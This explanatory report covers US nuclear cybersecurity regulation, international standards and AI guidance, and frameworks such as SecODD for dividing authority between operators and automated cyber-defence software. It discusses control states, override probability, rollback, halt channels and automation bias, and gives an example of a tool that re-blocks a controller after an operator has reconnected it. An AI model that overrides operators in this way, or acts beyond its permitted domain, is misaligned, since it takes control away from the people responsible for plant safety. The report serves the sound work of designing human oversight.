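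New plants licensed under Part 53 can use Section 73.110, a cybersecurity rule that starts from what an attack could cause, instead of Section 73.54, which protects the digital equipment that supports a list of functions.

The eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* requires a licensee to protect against two consequences. One is harm to the functions that prevent a release of radioactivity from exceeding dose limits outside the plant. The limit is 25 rem (0.25 sieverts) over any two hours for a person at the edge of the site, with a similar limit further away. The other is harm to the digital systems that the plant's physical security depends on. Protection should be stronger where the consequences are more serious.

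Regulatory Guide 5.96, which the NRC issued in March 2026, divides the analysis into three tiers:

- At the level of the whole facility, analysts look for accidents and physical intrusions that a cyberattack could bring about. They consider whether the plant's design already prevents the consequences.
- For the scenarios that remain, they work out what an attacker would have to do to the plant's functions, such as stopping a shutdown while hiding the rising temperature.
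- They then identify the systems that perform those functions, rank them by importance and trace the technical steps an attacker would need to take. The most critical systems get the strongest protection.

For a small reactor that removes its decay heat without pumps, the first tier might show that losing every pump would not cause a large release. The pump controllers would then need little protection under this part of the rule, and a monitor that isolated one by mistake would matter less. At a reactor that relies on pumps, the controllers would go on to the second and third tiers, as would any monitor able to disconnect them.

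This approach saves effort where the reactor's physics provides the safety, and it accounts for how the risk of automated response varies between designs. But analysts can protect only against scenarios they think of, and an attacker will look for one they missed. A list of protected functions is cruder but depends less on analysts foreseeing each attack.

The dose limit is also high. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, but the NRC estimates that no one at the edge of the site could have received as much as 0.1 rem, which is 1/250 of the limit. Read literally, the rule might not cover an attack with the same result. It may still cover equipment that prevents melting, because licensing studies assume worse releases than that one. A licensee would still do well to treat a melted core as unacceptable in the first tier, whatever the calculated dose.

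Section 73.110 keeps most of the practical duties in section 73.54. The licensee must still evaluate modifications before making them, be able to respond and recover, and keep records. Section 73.110 also adds "delay" to the required abilities to detect, respond and recover. A vendor might find this wording helpful because isolating a compromised computer can delay an attacker, but neither section requires such action to be automatic.

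### The June 2026 proposal

On 23 June 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its security rules, in response to a May 2025 executive order directing it to reduce unnecessary burdens and focus on credible risks. The package is about 250 pages long and covers topics from drug testing to spent fuel storage, according to ANS's *NRC proposes security regulation changes*. Several parts would affect the monitor.

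The largest change to the guidance is DG-5085, a new draft of Regulatory Guide 5.71 listed in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026). It would remove about 19 per cent of the controls, or about 28 if the starting point is the 147 in the Inspector General's audit. The NRC says it wants plants to concentrate on safety and security more than on general good practice in computing, and to get credit for sound measures they already use.

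The cut would have limited immediate effect because only one operating plant based its plan on Regulatory Guide 5.71. The other 54 follow NEI 08-09 and would have to change their plans to benefit. Even with fewer controls, plants would still have to evaluate the monitor before installing it, because the regulation itself requires it.

The proposal would let new applicants under the older licensing rules, Parts 50 and 52, choose between section 73.54 and the consequence-based section 73.110. Only Part 53 plants have that choice now. It is less clear whether an existing plant could switch. The proposal offers the choice to new applicants, but the accompanying draft guide, the NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (DG-5103, 2026), also covers companies that already hold Part 50 or 52 licences. An existing plant that wanted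 to use section 73.110 would need the NRC to clarify this.

The proposal would also delete section 73.58 and put a shorter duty in section 73.55, the rule on physical protection. Licensees would have to evaluate and manage changes to safety and security activities to prevent or reduce harm to either. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers the present wording too detailed for a regulation and better suited to guidance. The basic duty would remain, but the explicit mention of unplanned activities and system reconfiguration might be lost. That mention is the clearest support in the present rules for assessing automatic isolations in advance. The NRC could preserve it by using an automated security tool as an example in the new guidance.

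"Reasonable assurance" would replace "high assurance" in section 73.54. The commissioners decided in 2016 that the two phrases meant the same thing in practice, even though the new one sounds weaker, and the 2022 draft guide already treated them as equivalent. Reviews of the cybersecurity programme would also be separate from those of physical security.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the proposal, saying the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past", according to an NRC press release. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected on the day the proposal came out. The group's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) warns that owners could "dramatically weaken" their protection against terrorist attacks, which might cause meltdowns and widespread contamination. It describes the proposal's aim as "simply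 to save reactor owners money".

The main objection is about terrorism in general, not the cyber provisions in particular. The proposal's biggest relaxations are to physical security. It would drop the minimum of ten armed responders, halve the number of tactical drills and, with the NRC's approval, let some plants rely entirely on outside police or other off-site forces. The NRC estimates that the whole package would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, but that figure doesn't show how much would come from the cybersecurity changes.

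The cyber changes look milder than the physical ones. A plant that dropped 28 controls of little value could spend the time saved on its most important equipment, and the wording about assurance changes almost nothing. The changes are more concerning when combined with less frequent inspections. A licensee would have fewer specific controls to meet and more freedom to interpret the rest, and its choices would go unchecked for longer. That might be acceptable for a tool that only monitors, but for one that can disconnect cooling equipment, an independent review before installation would be a sensible replacement for the lost scrutiny, even if no rule required it.

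The NRC's *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) extended the original 27 July 2026 deadline for public comments. The security rule was still pending in late October. In *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, gHale (2026) reported on 28 October that the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the executive order was a different rule, which lets applicants reuse safety evidence from government demonstration reactors. The order called for final rules within 18 months, or by late November 2026, so a licensee choosing a monitor now should check which text is in force. The proposed security rule would take effect 30 days after publication, and licensees would have 180 days to comply. A plant that already met the existing rules on physical protection would not have to change its programme.

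## What do international standards and AI guidance add?

International standards give safety priority when a security measure would interfere with it. Newer guidance on AI adds that people should keep control of decisions that affect safety. Most of these texts are voluntary, though, and none bans automated cyber response outright.

### When safety and security conflict

The most detailed international guidance on protecting a nuclear plant's computers is the IAEA's *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities* (2021), which specialists call 17-T. If a safety measure and a security measure conflict, the IAEA advises the plant to keep the safety measure and find another way to meet the security requirement. It adds that "the absence of a security solution should never be accepted". Until the plant finds a solution, the IAEA advises it to reduce the risk by other means and not to rely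 on written rules alone for long. For example, an order forbidding contractors to connect laptops to a controller might be enough for a few weeks, but after that the plant would need something like a physical lock on the port.

This advice comes from a passage about commissioning, when engineers have time to compare designs. For an automated cyber response, they would have to settle any conflicts then, before switching the tool on.

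The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, has two relevant standards. IEC 62645 sets cybersecurity requirements for a nuclear plant's control and electrical systems, and IEC 62859 covers the coordination of cybersecurity with safety. Under both, security features must not impair safety functions. IEC's *Nuclear power plants* (2019), the amended text of IEC 62859, treats these systems as designed first for safety, with security added afterwards. It also encourages engineers to look for measures that serve both purposes. For instance, keeping the four channels of a protection system apart makes it harder for a fault or malware to spread between them.

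A security feature can impair a safety function by delaying it. Suppose a protection system must send its trip signal within 0.5 seconds of a dangerous reading and normally takes 0.45 seconds. A security check that added 0.1 seconds to every message would make every trip signal late, even if it never raised a false alarm or blocked a message.

IEC 62859 defines cybersecurity narrowly. SIST's *Nuclear power plants* (2020), the Slovenian edition of the standard, limits the term to preventing, detecting and reacting to malicious digital acts. A licensee that looked only for such acts could miss a security tool that blocks a healthy controller by mistake. Checking for conflicts between security and safety should reveal the problem.

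### What the IAEA's security levels would allow

The IAEA sorts a plant's functions into security levels by how much harm could result if they were compromised. It groups the devices that perform those functions into zones, and every device in a zone gets the protection that the most important one needs. The IAEA's example for a power plant has five levels, and level 1 is the strictest. The US scheme gives its strictest level the highest number.

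The table shows the example's main restrictions. The last column is an inference about a tool outside the zone trying to block a device inside it.

| Level | Typical system | Data from less protected networks | Remote maintenance | Could an outside tool block a device? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reactor protection | None | No | No |
| 2 | Operational control | Only acknowledgements or controlled signals | No | Almost certainly not |
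| 3 | Supervision in the control room | Limited, through a security gateway | Case by case | Only if the gateway allowed that command |
| 4 | Work permits and maintenance records | Authorised traffic, through a gateway | Yes, with controls | Yes, if authorised |
| 5 | Office computers | Internet access, with protection | Yes, for authorised users | Yes |

A tool inside a level 1 zone could still block devices there, but it would have to meet level 1 requirements. The IAEA advises that a device guarding a zone's boundary have the same level as the most important equipment it protects. A switch that could cut off a protection channel would therefore come under the two-person rule, which forbids anyone to work on it alone. Staff would also have to carry in every software update and install it under strict procedures.

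The IAEA also suggests that engineers consider putting redundant systems in separate zones. This is hard to combine with a single response tool that covers all four protection channels. The IAEA further suggests limiting how much networks change while they run, because predictable behaviour is easier to protect. The defence that kept changing network addresses in the water-plant tests went against this advice.

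Even so, the IAEA recommends that automatic protective measures complement those that need human action "where appropriate", though it doesn't specify which actions those are. It also notes that early detection at levels 4 and 5 gives a plant the chance to contain an attack before it reaches more important systems. An automated cyber response would also do the least harm at those levels.

The IAEA tells licensees to assume that the likelihood of an attack is 1 when they evaluate their defences against attacks that could release dangerous amounts of radioactivity. This is a cautious way to decide how strong the defences should be. It does not contradict the earlier example, in which only one alarm in 3,700 was real, because the decision to disconnect a pump controller in response to an alarm depends on how likely that alarm is to be real. Assuming a probability of 1 for each alarm would mean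 acting on every false one.

### Who has to follow these texts?

The IAEA's guidance isn't binding on any country, though a government can write it into its own rules. IEC standards are voluntary until a regulator, a licence or a contract requires them. European standards bodies adopted IEC 62859 unchanged in IEC's *Nuclear power plants* (2020). This adoption makes it easier for European regulators and buyers to require the standard, but does not itself oblige plants to follow it.

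Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, publishes Security Assessment Principles that describe what good security should achieve and let companies choose their methods. The ONR wrote them for its own inspectors, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from them. However, a company must by law follow its own security plan once the ONR has approved it under regulations from 2003, as the Sellafield prosecution showed.

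A British company could therefore propose automatic isolation if it could show that its plant would be more secure and just as safe. The approved plan would then limit what the tool could do. If the plan allowed it to isolate two maintenance computers, the company could not add a pump controller on its own. This approach suits companies that can judge a new tool well, but the ONR has found the industry's cyber maturity to be below the level expected.

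Canada relies more on a detailed standard, CSA N290.7, whose 2021 edition covers cybersecurity for nuclear facilities. It requires a cybersecurity programme to protect cyber essential assets, roughly the equivalent of critical digital assets in the United States. The standard has no legal force of its own, but the CNSC can make a plant follow it by including it in the licensing basis, the set of commitments on which the licence depends. A Canadian licensee would have to fit a response tool into that programme, whereas a British licensee would have more freedom to design its own programme.

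### What three regulators think of AI

In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (the CNSC, ONR and NRC) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They had been cooperating informally on new technology since March 2022, according to the CNSC's *Trilateral Principles Paper on the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Activities*. The regulators state that *Considerations* is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that approval of an AI system in one country would not commit the other two.

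The regulators sort uses of AI by how independently the software acts and how much its failure would matter. The table applies their scheme to cyber response, but the examples do not come from the regulators.

| | A person can check the output first | The software acts with little or no supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Failure would hardly affect safety | Recommends isolating an office laptop | Isolates an office laptop |
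| Failure could seriously affect safety | Recommends isolating a pump controller | Isolates a pump controller |

AI uses in the bottom right corner are the hardest to justify. People may not have time to check the AI's output, so either the AI must work properly or sturdier equipment must limit the damage when it doesn't. For some uses, the regulators expect the consequences of failure to be so serious that using AI at all would be "very challenging to justify".

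They also warn that a use of AI can look harmless when it isn't. In their example, AI analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, which trips the reactor and puts extra demands on the safety systems. The AI never acted directly on a safety system, and neither did the networks that caused problems at Browns Ferry and Hatch.

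A footnote in the paper distinguishes automation from autonomy, which is especially useful for judging security tools. Automated systems, such as a reactor protection system, follow rules that people set in advance, while autonomous software can respond to situations nobody programmed it for. A tool that disconnects any device missing from an approved list is therefore automated but not autonomous, and much of the regulators' caution about AI does not apply to it. A tool that learns to recognize hostile traffic and selects its own response is at least partly autonomous. Vendors may sell both as "AI-powered", so a licensee should ask how each tool selects its response.

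### How can a plant use something whose failure rate nobody knows?

The CNSC, ONR and NRC say that no method exists for working out how likely an AI component is to fail. They also think that for most AI systems, testing alone can't give significant assurance of safety. They suggest getting that assurance from the equipment around the AI, such as conventional equipment that limits what the AI can do.

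A simple calculation shows why this could work. Let $q$ be the unknown probability that the AI makes a dangerous mistake, and $r$ the probability that an independent protection system fails when that mistake creates a need for it. The probability that both happen is

$$q \times r \leq r$$

With the four-channel protection system from the earlier example, $r$ is about 4 in a million. The combined probability can't be higher than that, even if the AI is always wrong.

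This argument depends on the AI being unable to affect the protection system. If the AI can also isolate the protection channels, a single mistake could both create the danger and remove the protection. The combined probability could then be as high as $q$, whose value nobody knows. Limiting what the AI can reach therefore matters more than slightly improving its accuracy.

The regulators are also concerned about how operators would respond to AI. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and notice when it malfunctions, but many AI systems give them little idea of how an output was produced. Operators might distrust such a system and second-guess everything it does, or trust it so much that they stop checking it and are no longer a useful backup.

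The regulators want designers to settle how control passes from the AI to a person and when it may pass back. Suppose an operator reconnects a controller that a security tool has blocked. If the traffic still looks suspicious, the tool may block the controller again a second later. The operator can't use their formal authority unless the design stops the tool from blocking the controller again until a person allows it.

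AI standards written for nuclear plants are unlikely soon, so the regulators recommend starting with existing standards and looking for gaps. The NRC's public work on the subject has been mostly preparatory. Its *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* describes a meeting on how existing rules apply to AI, held partly to prepare for future safety reviews. For the sixth workshop in the series, the NRC planned updates on its AI strategy and talks by researchers and companies. These meetings do not create rules, but they may help a licensee anticipate the NRC's questions.

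### Advice for industrial control systems

The firmest statement about AI comes from outside the nuclear industry, in voluntary guidance on its use in industrial systems of all kinds. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) concludes that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such systems. CISA wrote it with Australia's cybersecurity agency, the FBI, the National Security Agency and agencies from five other countries, including Britain and Canada.

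CISA and its partners are less strict about other kinds of AI. They advise companies to limit how much AI actively controls industrial equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can get worse before operators notice them. They do not forbid such control or set a threshold for it.

They define safety as physical safety, so isolating an office laptop would not normally be a safety decision. Isolating a controller for the cooling water supply could be one, even if the software did it purely for security. A vendor therefore can't reasonably dismiss the advice on the grounds that its product is a security tool.

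CISA and its partners are more specific than the nuclear regulators about fallback. They say a company should decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. The company should also add AI failures to its safety and incident procedures and make sure staff can still run the equipment without the AI. The agencies suggest training people to check the AI's output against other sensors, or even their own senses. Hearing a pump run, for example, gives an operator evidence that an attacker on the network can't easily fake.

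The guidance recommends testing first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic equipment that isn't in service, and only then at the plant. It also recommends that companies compare the number of false alarms with how often real events occur, which a vendor's claim of 99 per cent accuracy doesn't show. The AI's actions should be recorded under its own identity so that investigators can tell whether a person or the software disconnected a device.

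The principles leave room for automated cyber response. CISA and its partners list autonomous defence of office and industrial systems among the uses of computers on a company's business network. But they prefer designs that send data out of the industrial network without giving the AI lasting access back in. Such designs would largely confine an autonomous defence tool to the business network.

Five companies that sell security products, including Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks, contributed to the document. They have a commercial interest in automated defence, so any influence they had is unlikely to have made the text more cautious.

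### What US plants use AI for now

In 2026, US plants use AI mainly to find, sort and interpret information. Diablo Canyon, in California, was an early adopter of generative AI. Its owner announced in November 2024 that staff would use Neutron Enterprise to search the plant's technical documents. Other plants use machine learning to sort problem reports from staff or to predict when equipment will need maintenance. The industry assistant NIVA similarly gives people information and advice and leaves them to decide what to do.

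If a document-search assistant finds the wrong procedure, an engineer still has to accept it, someone has to approve the work, and a technician has to carry it out. Any of them may notice the mistake. A security tool that isolates a controller acts without those steps, so years of successful document search would be little evidence about whether to trust it.

Advice can still cause harm if people stop checking it. In an invented example, staff ask an assistant 50 questions a day and 2 per cent of the answers are wrong. If staff catch 95 per cent of the errors, one wrong answer gets through about every 20 days. If they come to trust the assistant and catch only half, one gets through about every two days, even though the software is no worse. The example shows why the CNSC, ONR and NRC worry about complacency even when a person makes the final decision.

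### Where a person must decide, and where software may act

The table compares the texts. The last column is partly an inference, because few of them discuss automated cyber response directly.

| Text | Is it binding? | What does it expect of people? | Where could software act by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA guidance, 17-T | No, unless a country adopts it | Resolve conflicts in favour of safety, and control changes strictly | Where automatic protection is "appropriate" |
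| IEC 62645 and 62859 | Only where a regulator, licence or contract requires them | Make sure security does not impair safety functions | Where safety functions are unaffected |
| ONR security principles | No, but the approved security plan is | Justify the chosen methods | Wherever the approved plan allows it |
| CSA N290.7 | Where it is part of a plant's licensing basis | Run a cybersecurity programme | Wherever the programme can justify it |
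| CNSC, ONR and NRC paper | No | Oversee AI and be able to take over | Where failure is tolerable or other equipment limits the harm |
| CISA principles | No | Take responsibility for safety, and stay involved in critical actions | Mainly on business networks |

The two AI texts agree most clearly that people should remain responsible for safety and be able to take back control from the software. Neither text requires a person to approve every action. The nuclear regulators give the automatic reactor trip as an example of ordinary automation.

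The texts are least helpful on AI tools that block equipment inside a nuclear plant. The IAEA published 17-T in 2021, before today's AI agents existed. The three regulators left AI-assisted intrusion out of their paper, and CISA and its partners wrote for industry in general. None of this advice is binding, and a licensee would have to combine all three texts with national rules. The NRC's rules, for example, neither forbid nor require automatic isolation.

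That combination gives fairly clear answers for extreme cases. Software that isolates office laptops by a fixed rule is compatible with every text in the table. A language model that could disconnect reactor protection channels would go against the advice of CISA and its partners and be very hard to reconcile with the IAEA's level 1 restrictions or the IEC standards. The texts leave much more room for disagreement about maintenance computers and control-room workstations, where either an attack or a mistaken block could be serious.

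## How could authority be divided between people and software?

A plant could let security software only advise, let it take a short list of approved actions, or let it defend the network freely while people supervise. The main difference is when people decide. They decide before each action if the software only advises, before the software is switched on if it is limited to approved actions, and often only after it has acted if it defends freely.

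### Three positions

The case for limiting software to advice is that operators have knowledge the software lacks, such as why a pump is running oddly today. CISA and its partner agencies add that making response decisions keeps staff in practice for an emergency. There is also little evidence that giving software more authority works. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, audited 22 systems that use language models to help run large online services. Fourteen only advised, and six could also search for evidence on their own. The other two could make changes within tight limits, but neither had been tested for outcomes in a controlled trial in live service. An online service can often restart a failed server without hurting anyone, so a nuclear plant has little reason to give software this authority before online services do.

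Supporters of pre-authorised actions reply that people make better decisions in advance, with the plant drawings in front of them, than at 2 a.m. during an alarm. Software can then act within seconds. If it may take only reversible actions outside the safety systems, a mistake should do little harm, and the protection system remains as a backup. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which advises industrial sites to assume that an intruder is already inside, comes close to this position. It recommends that response plans define in advance when and where to disconnect systems and who has authority to do so. It does not extend that authority to software, but a plant that had done this work would have most of what it needed to write a list of actions the software may take.

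The main argument for wide autonomy is that a list of approved actions covers only what somebody foresaw. A defender restricted to ten approved actions may run out of useful ones against an AI agent that keeps changing its approach. Security teams may also have to make hundreds of decisions during one incident, according to *Self-Healing by design* (Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen, 2026).

*Summary of Autonomous Cyber Defense*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, described the defensive agents of the time as rudimentary but the remaining barriers as surmountable. In 2023, CSET and Britain's Alan Turing Institute expected success to take years. AI agents have improved greatly since, as AISI's tests of attacking agents show. But those tests measured how well agents break into a network, which is a different skill from defending one without disrupting it.

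Frazer-Nash's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (2025) describes a British military programme that aims for "Full Auto" defence of military platforms, but the concepts it lists as ready for use support human defenders. Wide autonomy also makes more sense on a warship, which may be under fire with no analyst to spare, than at a nuclear plant, where operators can usually shut down the reactor and take time to think.

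### SecODD, step by step

SecODD, the framework by Kang and colleagues, turns pre-authorisation into rules that an auditor can check. It borrows the idea of an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a self-driving car may drive itself. For example, a car might be allowed to drive itself on motorways in dry weather but have to hand over to the driver otherwise.

An organisation first sorts its assets into classes ($A$), then does the same for periods of time ($T$), the sensitivity of the data ($D$) and the possible responses ($P$). The software's permitted domain is a chosen set of combinations:

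$$\text{permitted domain} \subseteq A \times T \times D \times P$$

Four classes of asset, three periods, two levels of data and five responses give 120 combinations, and the organisation might permit software to act in 20 of them. In Kang and colleagues' example for an ordinary company, software may isolate a test machine during normal supervised operation but not during maintenance. Special conditions can temporarily expand what the software may do. For example, a severe ransomware warning, combined with a recent check that the system is trustworthy, might let it isolate a live server. A plant would have to be careful with such exceptions, because an intruder may be able to fake the warning.

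At any moment the software is in one of four control states:

- In the advisory state it proposes an action and a person approves it.
- In the reversible automated state it acts by itself, and staff must be able to undo the action within a set time.
- In the high-impact automated state it takes serious actions that people authorised in advance, and people must review them afterwards.
- In the halt state people have suspended it and cut its authority to a minimum.

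Alarms, human overrides and failed update checks can move the software between states. Staff must be able to halt it through at least two independent channels.

The framework also measures human oversight. For control state $s$ at time $t$, the intervention probability is

$$P_{\text{int}}(s,t) = \Pr(\text{a qualified person overrides within } \tau \mid s,t)$$

where $\tau$ is the time allowed. Suppose staff rehearse 20 overrides by day and 20 at night, with a limit of five minutes, and succeed in 19 and 12 of them. The estimates are 95 per cent by day and 60 per cent at night.

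This is a problem because software is most useful at night, when people are slowest to respond. If a person could always step in before the attacker did harm, the software wouldn't need to act first. The plant can solve this by setting $\tau$ according to how long it can tolerate a mistaken action, rather than by the attacker's speed. A plant might manage for hours without one maintenance computer, which gives a person hours to correct the mistake. It might manage for only a minute without a water-supply controller, which is too little time for anyone to correct it.

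Every reversible action needs a rehearsed way of undoing it, called a rollback. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the software loses its authority to act until staff have tested it again. Rollback restores the network but can't undo a reactor trip, so engineers would have to judge whether an action is reversible by its effect on the plant.

The last requirement is a tamper-evident log of the software's inputs, which version was running, what it did and who overrode it. Each entry can carry a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that changing an old entry creates a detectable mismatch. For high-impact software, Kang and colleagues recommend sending the log through a one-way channel to a store the software can't rewrite. By default, an audit passes if 95 per cent of the required records are available. That seems lenient for a reactor, since the missing 5 per cent could include the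 records needed to explain an accident.

### The false alarm, audited

Kang and colleagues test the framework on the approved data transfer that software misidentifies as ransomware. The audit first identifies the control state as reversible automated. It then checks the permitted domain, and the software fails this check because nobody had given it information about the transfer. The log is complete, a person could have intervened in time, and the rollback works.

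A score then helps to show where responsibility lies:

$$L = \alpha\,[\text{outside the domain}] + \beta\,(1-P_{\text{int}}) + \gamma\,[\text{a safeguard failed}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 if not, and the organisation or its regulator chooses the weights. With all weights set to 1, a $P_{\text{int}}$ of 95 per cent and no other failed safeguards, the score is 1.05, compared with 0.05 for the same action inside the domain. Most of the responsibility falls on the organisation that didn't supply the schedule. The review also covers whether the vendor had tested the software for changing conditions and whether the infrastructure provider had delivered the logs properly.

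Three limits on the software's authority are sensible. The software should go back to advising when the schedule is missing, need two independent signs of ransomware before it isolates anything, and lose its authority if it keeps making the same mistake on the same class of equipment. The first limit would let an attacker switch off the automatic defence by taking the schedule offline, so the schedule would need protection too.

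Kang and colleagues describe this evaluation as analytic, not a measurement of a working security team. The passes and failures follow from the scenario's assumptions, so they show that an auditor could apply the framework but not that it prevents accidents. The scenario also shows how hard it is to classify actions. The software freezes an account that a program on a critical server uses. Elsewhere, the framework gives this as an example of a high-impact action, but the scenario treats it as merely reversible.

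### Levels of autonomy

Finner and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO describe three levels of autonomy, with ships and aircraft in mind. At the low level, the software mainly keeps logs. At the medium level, it may make limited changes but needs approval for several others. At the high level, it makes high-stakes decisions without people and can change its own rules. The table shows approximate matches between these levels, SecODD's states, and Zhao and colleagues' levels.

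| What the software may do | SecODD | Finner and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record or score data | No separate state | Low | Offline analytic |
| Advise | Advisory | Between low and medium | Copilot or read-only investigator |
| Act after a person approves | Advisory | Medium | Supervised operator |
| Take reversible actions approved in advance | Reversible automated | Medium | Bounded closed loop |
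| Take high-impact actions without asking | High-impact automated, if approved in advance | High | None |
| Change its own rules | None | High | None |

A single level for a whole product is too coarse for a power plant, where the same tool might reasonably isolate a laptop but not a pump controller. SecODD's combinations of asset, time and response handle this better. Labels can also mislead. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) uses "human-in-the-loop" for a level at which software carries out defined tasks and involves analysts only in exceptional cases. A licensee that bought a product with this label might wrongly believe that a person approved each action.

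Finner and colleagues' more useful idea is a proportional response. They compare cyber defence to an antelope's immune system, which quiets down while the animal runs from a lion. A ship might likewise keep an important radar running even though an intruder has probably compromised it. At a nuclear plant, the equivalent would be to suspend automatic blocking just after a reactor trip, when the operators most need their displays.

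In a demonstration by Finner and colleagues, a program that helps steer a vehicle has a main version and a simpler alternative. The defence regularly restarts each version from a clean copy, so it does not depend on detecting an attack. Before restarting the main version, it could show the user a countdown with buttons to go ahead or postpone, but the user can't postpone indefinitely. This is a design illustration, and Finner and colleagues do not measure how users respond to the countdown.

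### An illustration for a plant

The next table applies these ideas to an imaginary American plant. It isn't a regulator's scheme, and a real plant would have to check every entry against its own equipment and licence. Blocking means refusing one connection, and isolating means disconnecting a whole device. The shift manager is the senior licensed operator in charge.

| Equipment | Observe | Alert | Block | Isolate | Change software |
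|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business network | Software, because copying records does little harm | Software, to the cyber analyst | Software, except for links that emergency functions use | Software for office computers, the analyst for shared servers | IT staff, after testing, because updates can crash machines |
| Plant computer | Software, from a copy of the traffic | Software, to the control room and the analyst together | Software for listed maintenance computers, the shift manager for the rest | Shift manager, because operators may lose readings | Engineers, with the control room's agreement |
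| Control systems | Software, from a copy of the traffic | Software, to both | Shift manager, with the consent of the operator at the controls, because power may change | The same people, once operators have another way to control the equipment | Engineers, normally during an outage |
| Protection system | Software, through a one-way link | Software, to both | Shift manager, within the licence's limits, because protection may be lost | The same, one channel at a time | Engineers, under an approved change and with the reactor shut down |

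Software may observe and alert everywhere, as long as it works from copies of the plant's messages and can't slow the originals. It has less authority to act on equipment closer to the reactor, because a mistake there does harm sooner.

Suppose the reactor is at full power at 2 a.m. A maintenance computer that someone left connected to the plant computer's network starts sending commands to a controller for the steam generators' water supply.

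| Time | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00:00 | The monitor detects commands that this computer has never sent before | Software |
| 02:00:05 | It saves extra records and alerts the control room and the on-call analyst | Software |
| 02:00:10 | It confirms that the computer is on the approved list, carries no plant readings and has no work scheduled, and that no trip is in progress. It then blocks the computer's connection to the controller | Software, under an approval from the shift manager and the security team |
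| 02:02 | Operators compare the water level on their screen with a hardwired gauge, and the two agree | Operators |
| 02:06 | The shift manager phones the maintenance team, learns that nobody is using the computer, and leaves the block in place | Shift manager |
| 02:45 | The analyst logs in, finds that some commands reached the controller before the block, and advises isolating it | Shift manager, on the analyst's advice |
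| 02:55 | The shift manager agrees, provided the operators first control the water by a manual route that bypasses the controller | Shift manager, with the consent of the operator at the controls |
| 03:10 | The level is steady under manual control, and a technician disconnects the controller | Shift manager |

The block took ten seconds and the isolation took 70 minutes. The delay was worthwhile because isolating the controller at once could have cut off the water. If the commands already sent had made the water level fall, the operators would have taken manual control much earlier, without waiting for the analyst.

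In a false alarm, the phone call at 02:06 might reach a technician who had started a repair without logging it. The shift manager could then lift the block at 02:08, after delaying the repair by about eight minutes. If the maintenance schedule had been unavailable, the software would only have alerted people, and a real attacker would have had at least six more minutes.

### Does anyone really check?

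The table assigns the most serious decisions to people, but human approval is a weak check if the person always agrees with the software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms with advice they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the advice was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones.

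These were specialists doing familiar work, but the advice was invented and had an unusually high error rate. A meta-analysis cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect, with wrong advice from clinical software making a wrong judgement 26 per cent more likely. It is less clear whether time pressure makes this worse. In an experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. An approval screen that required one click to accept an action but a long form to reject it would encourage the same behaviour.

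*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), however, counted four studies that did not find automation bias, alongside nine that did. All four used experts on tasks that suited their work, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy at West Point had about 61 per cent lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks (regression coefficient −0.937; 95 per cent confidence interval roughly 19 to 81 per cent lower).

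The most relevant result comes from Norway's Halden project, which studies control-room crews in simulators. *Experiments performed in Halden simulators* (Bye, 2020) describes a test of computerised procedures that sometimes displayed the wrong result for a step. Unlicensed operators noticed when the screen wrongly showed a red cross, but not when it wrongly showed a green tick. In a follow-up at a plant's training simulator, the crew checked everything, as their written rules and training required.

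People stop work and check when they see a red cross, but carry on when they see a green tick. A security tool may therefore be more dangerous when it wrongly reports "no threat found" or "safe to reconnect" than when it raises an alarm. The follow-up suggests that training can prevent people from accepting a wrong all-clear, though checking adds to a supervisor's workload.

Asking a second person to approve may help less than it seems to. Suppose each of two people misses 20 per cent of the software's mistakes. If they check independently, only 4 per cent get past both, but if the second just follows the first, 20 per cent still do. In a flight-simulator study cited in *Check the box!*, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Participants did better when researchers had warned them about the bias and encouraged them to verify.

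Too many alarms cause the opposite error. If only one alarm in 3,700 is real, as in the earlier example, an operator who dismissed every alarm would be right 99.97 per cent of the time and would miss every attack. Control rooms are already busy. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, a study for the NRC by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, cites a figure of more than 1,000 alarm tiles in a typical control room. Its simulator results suggest that people watching for a change are still prone to lapses of attention even when automation helps them.

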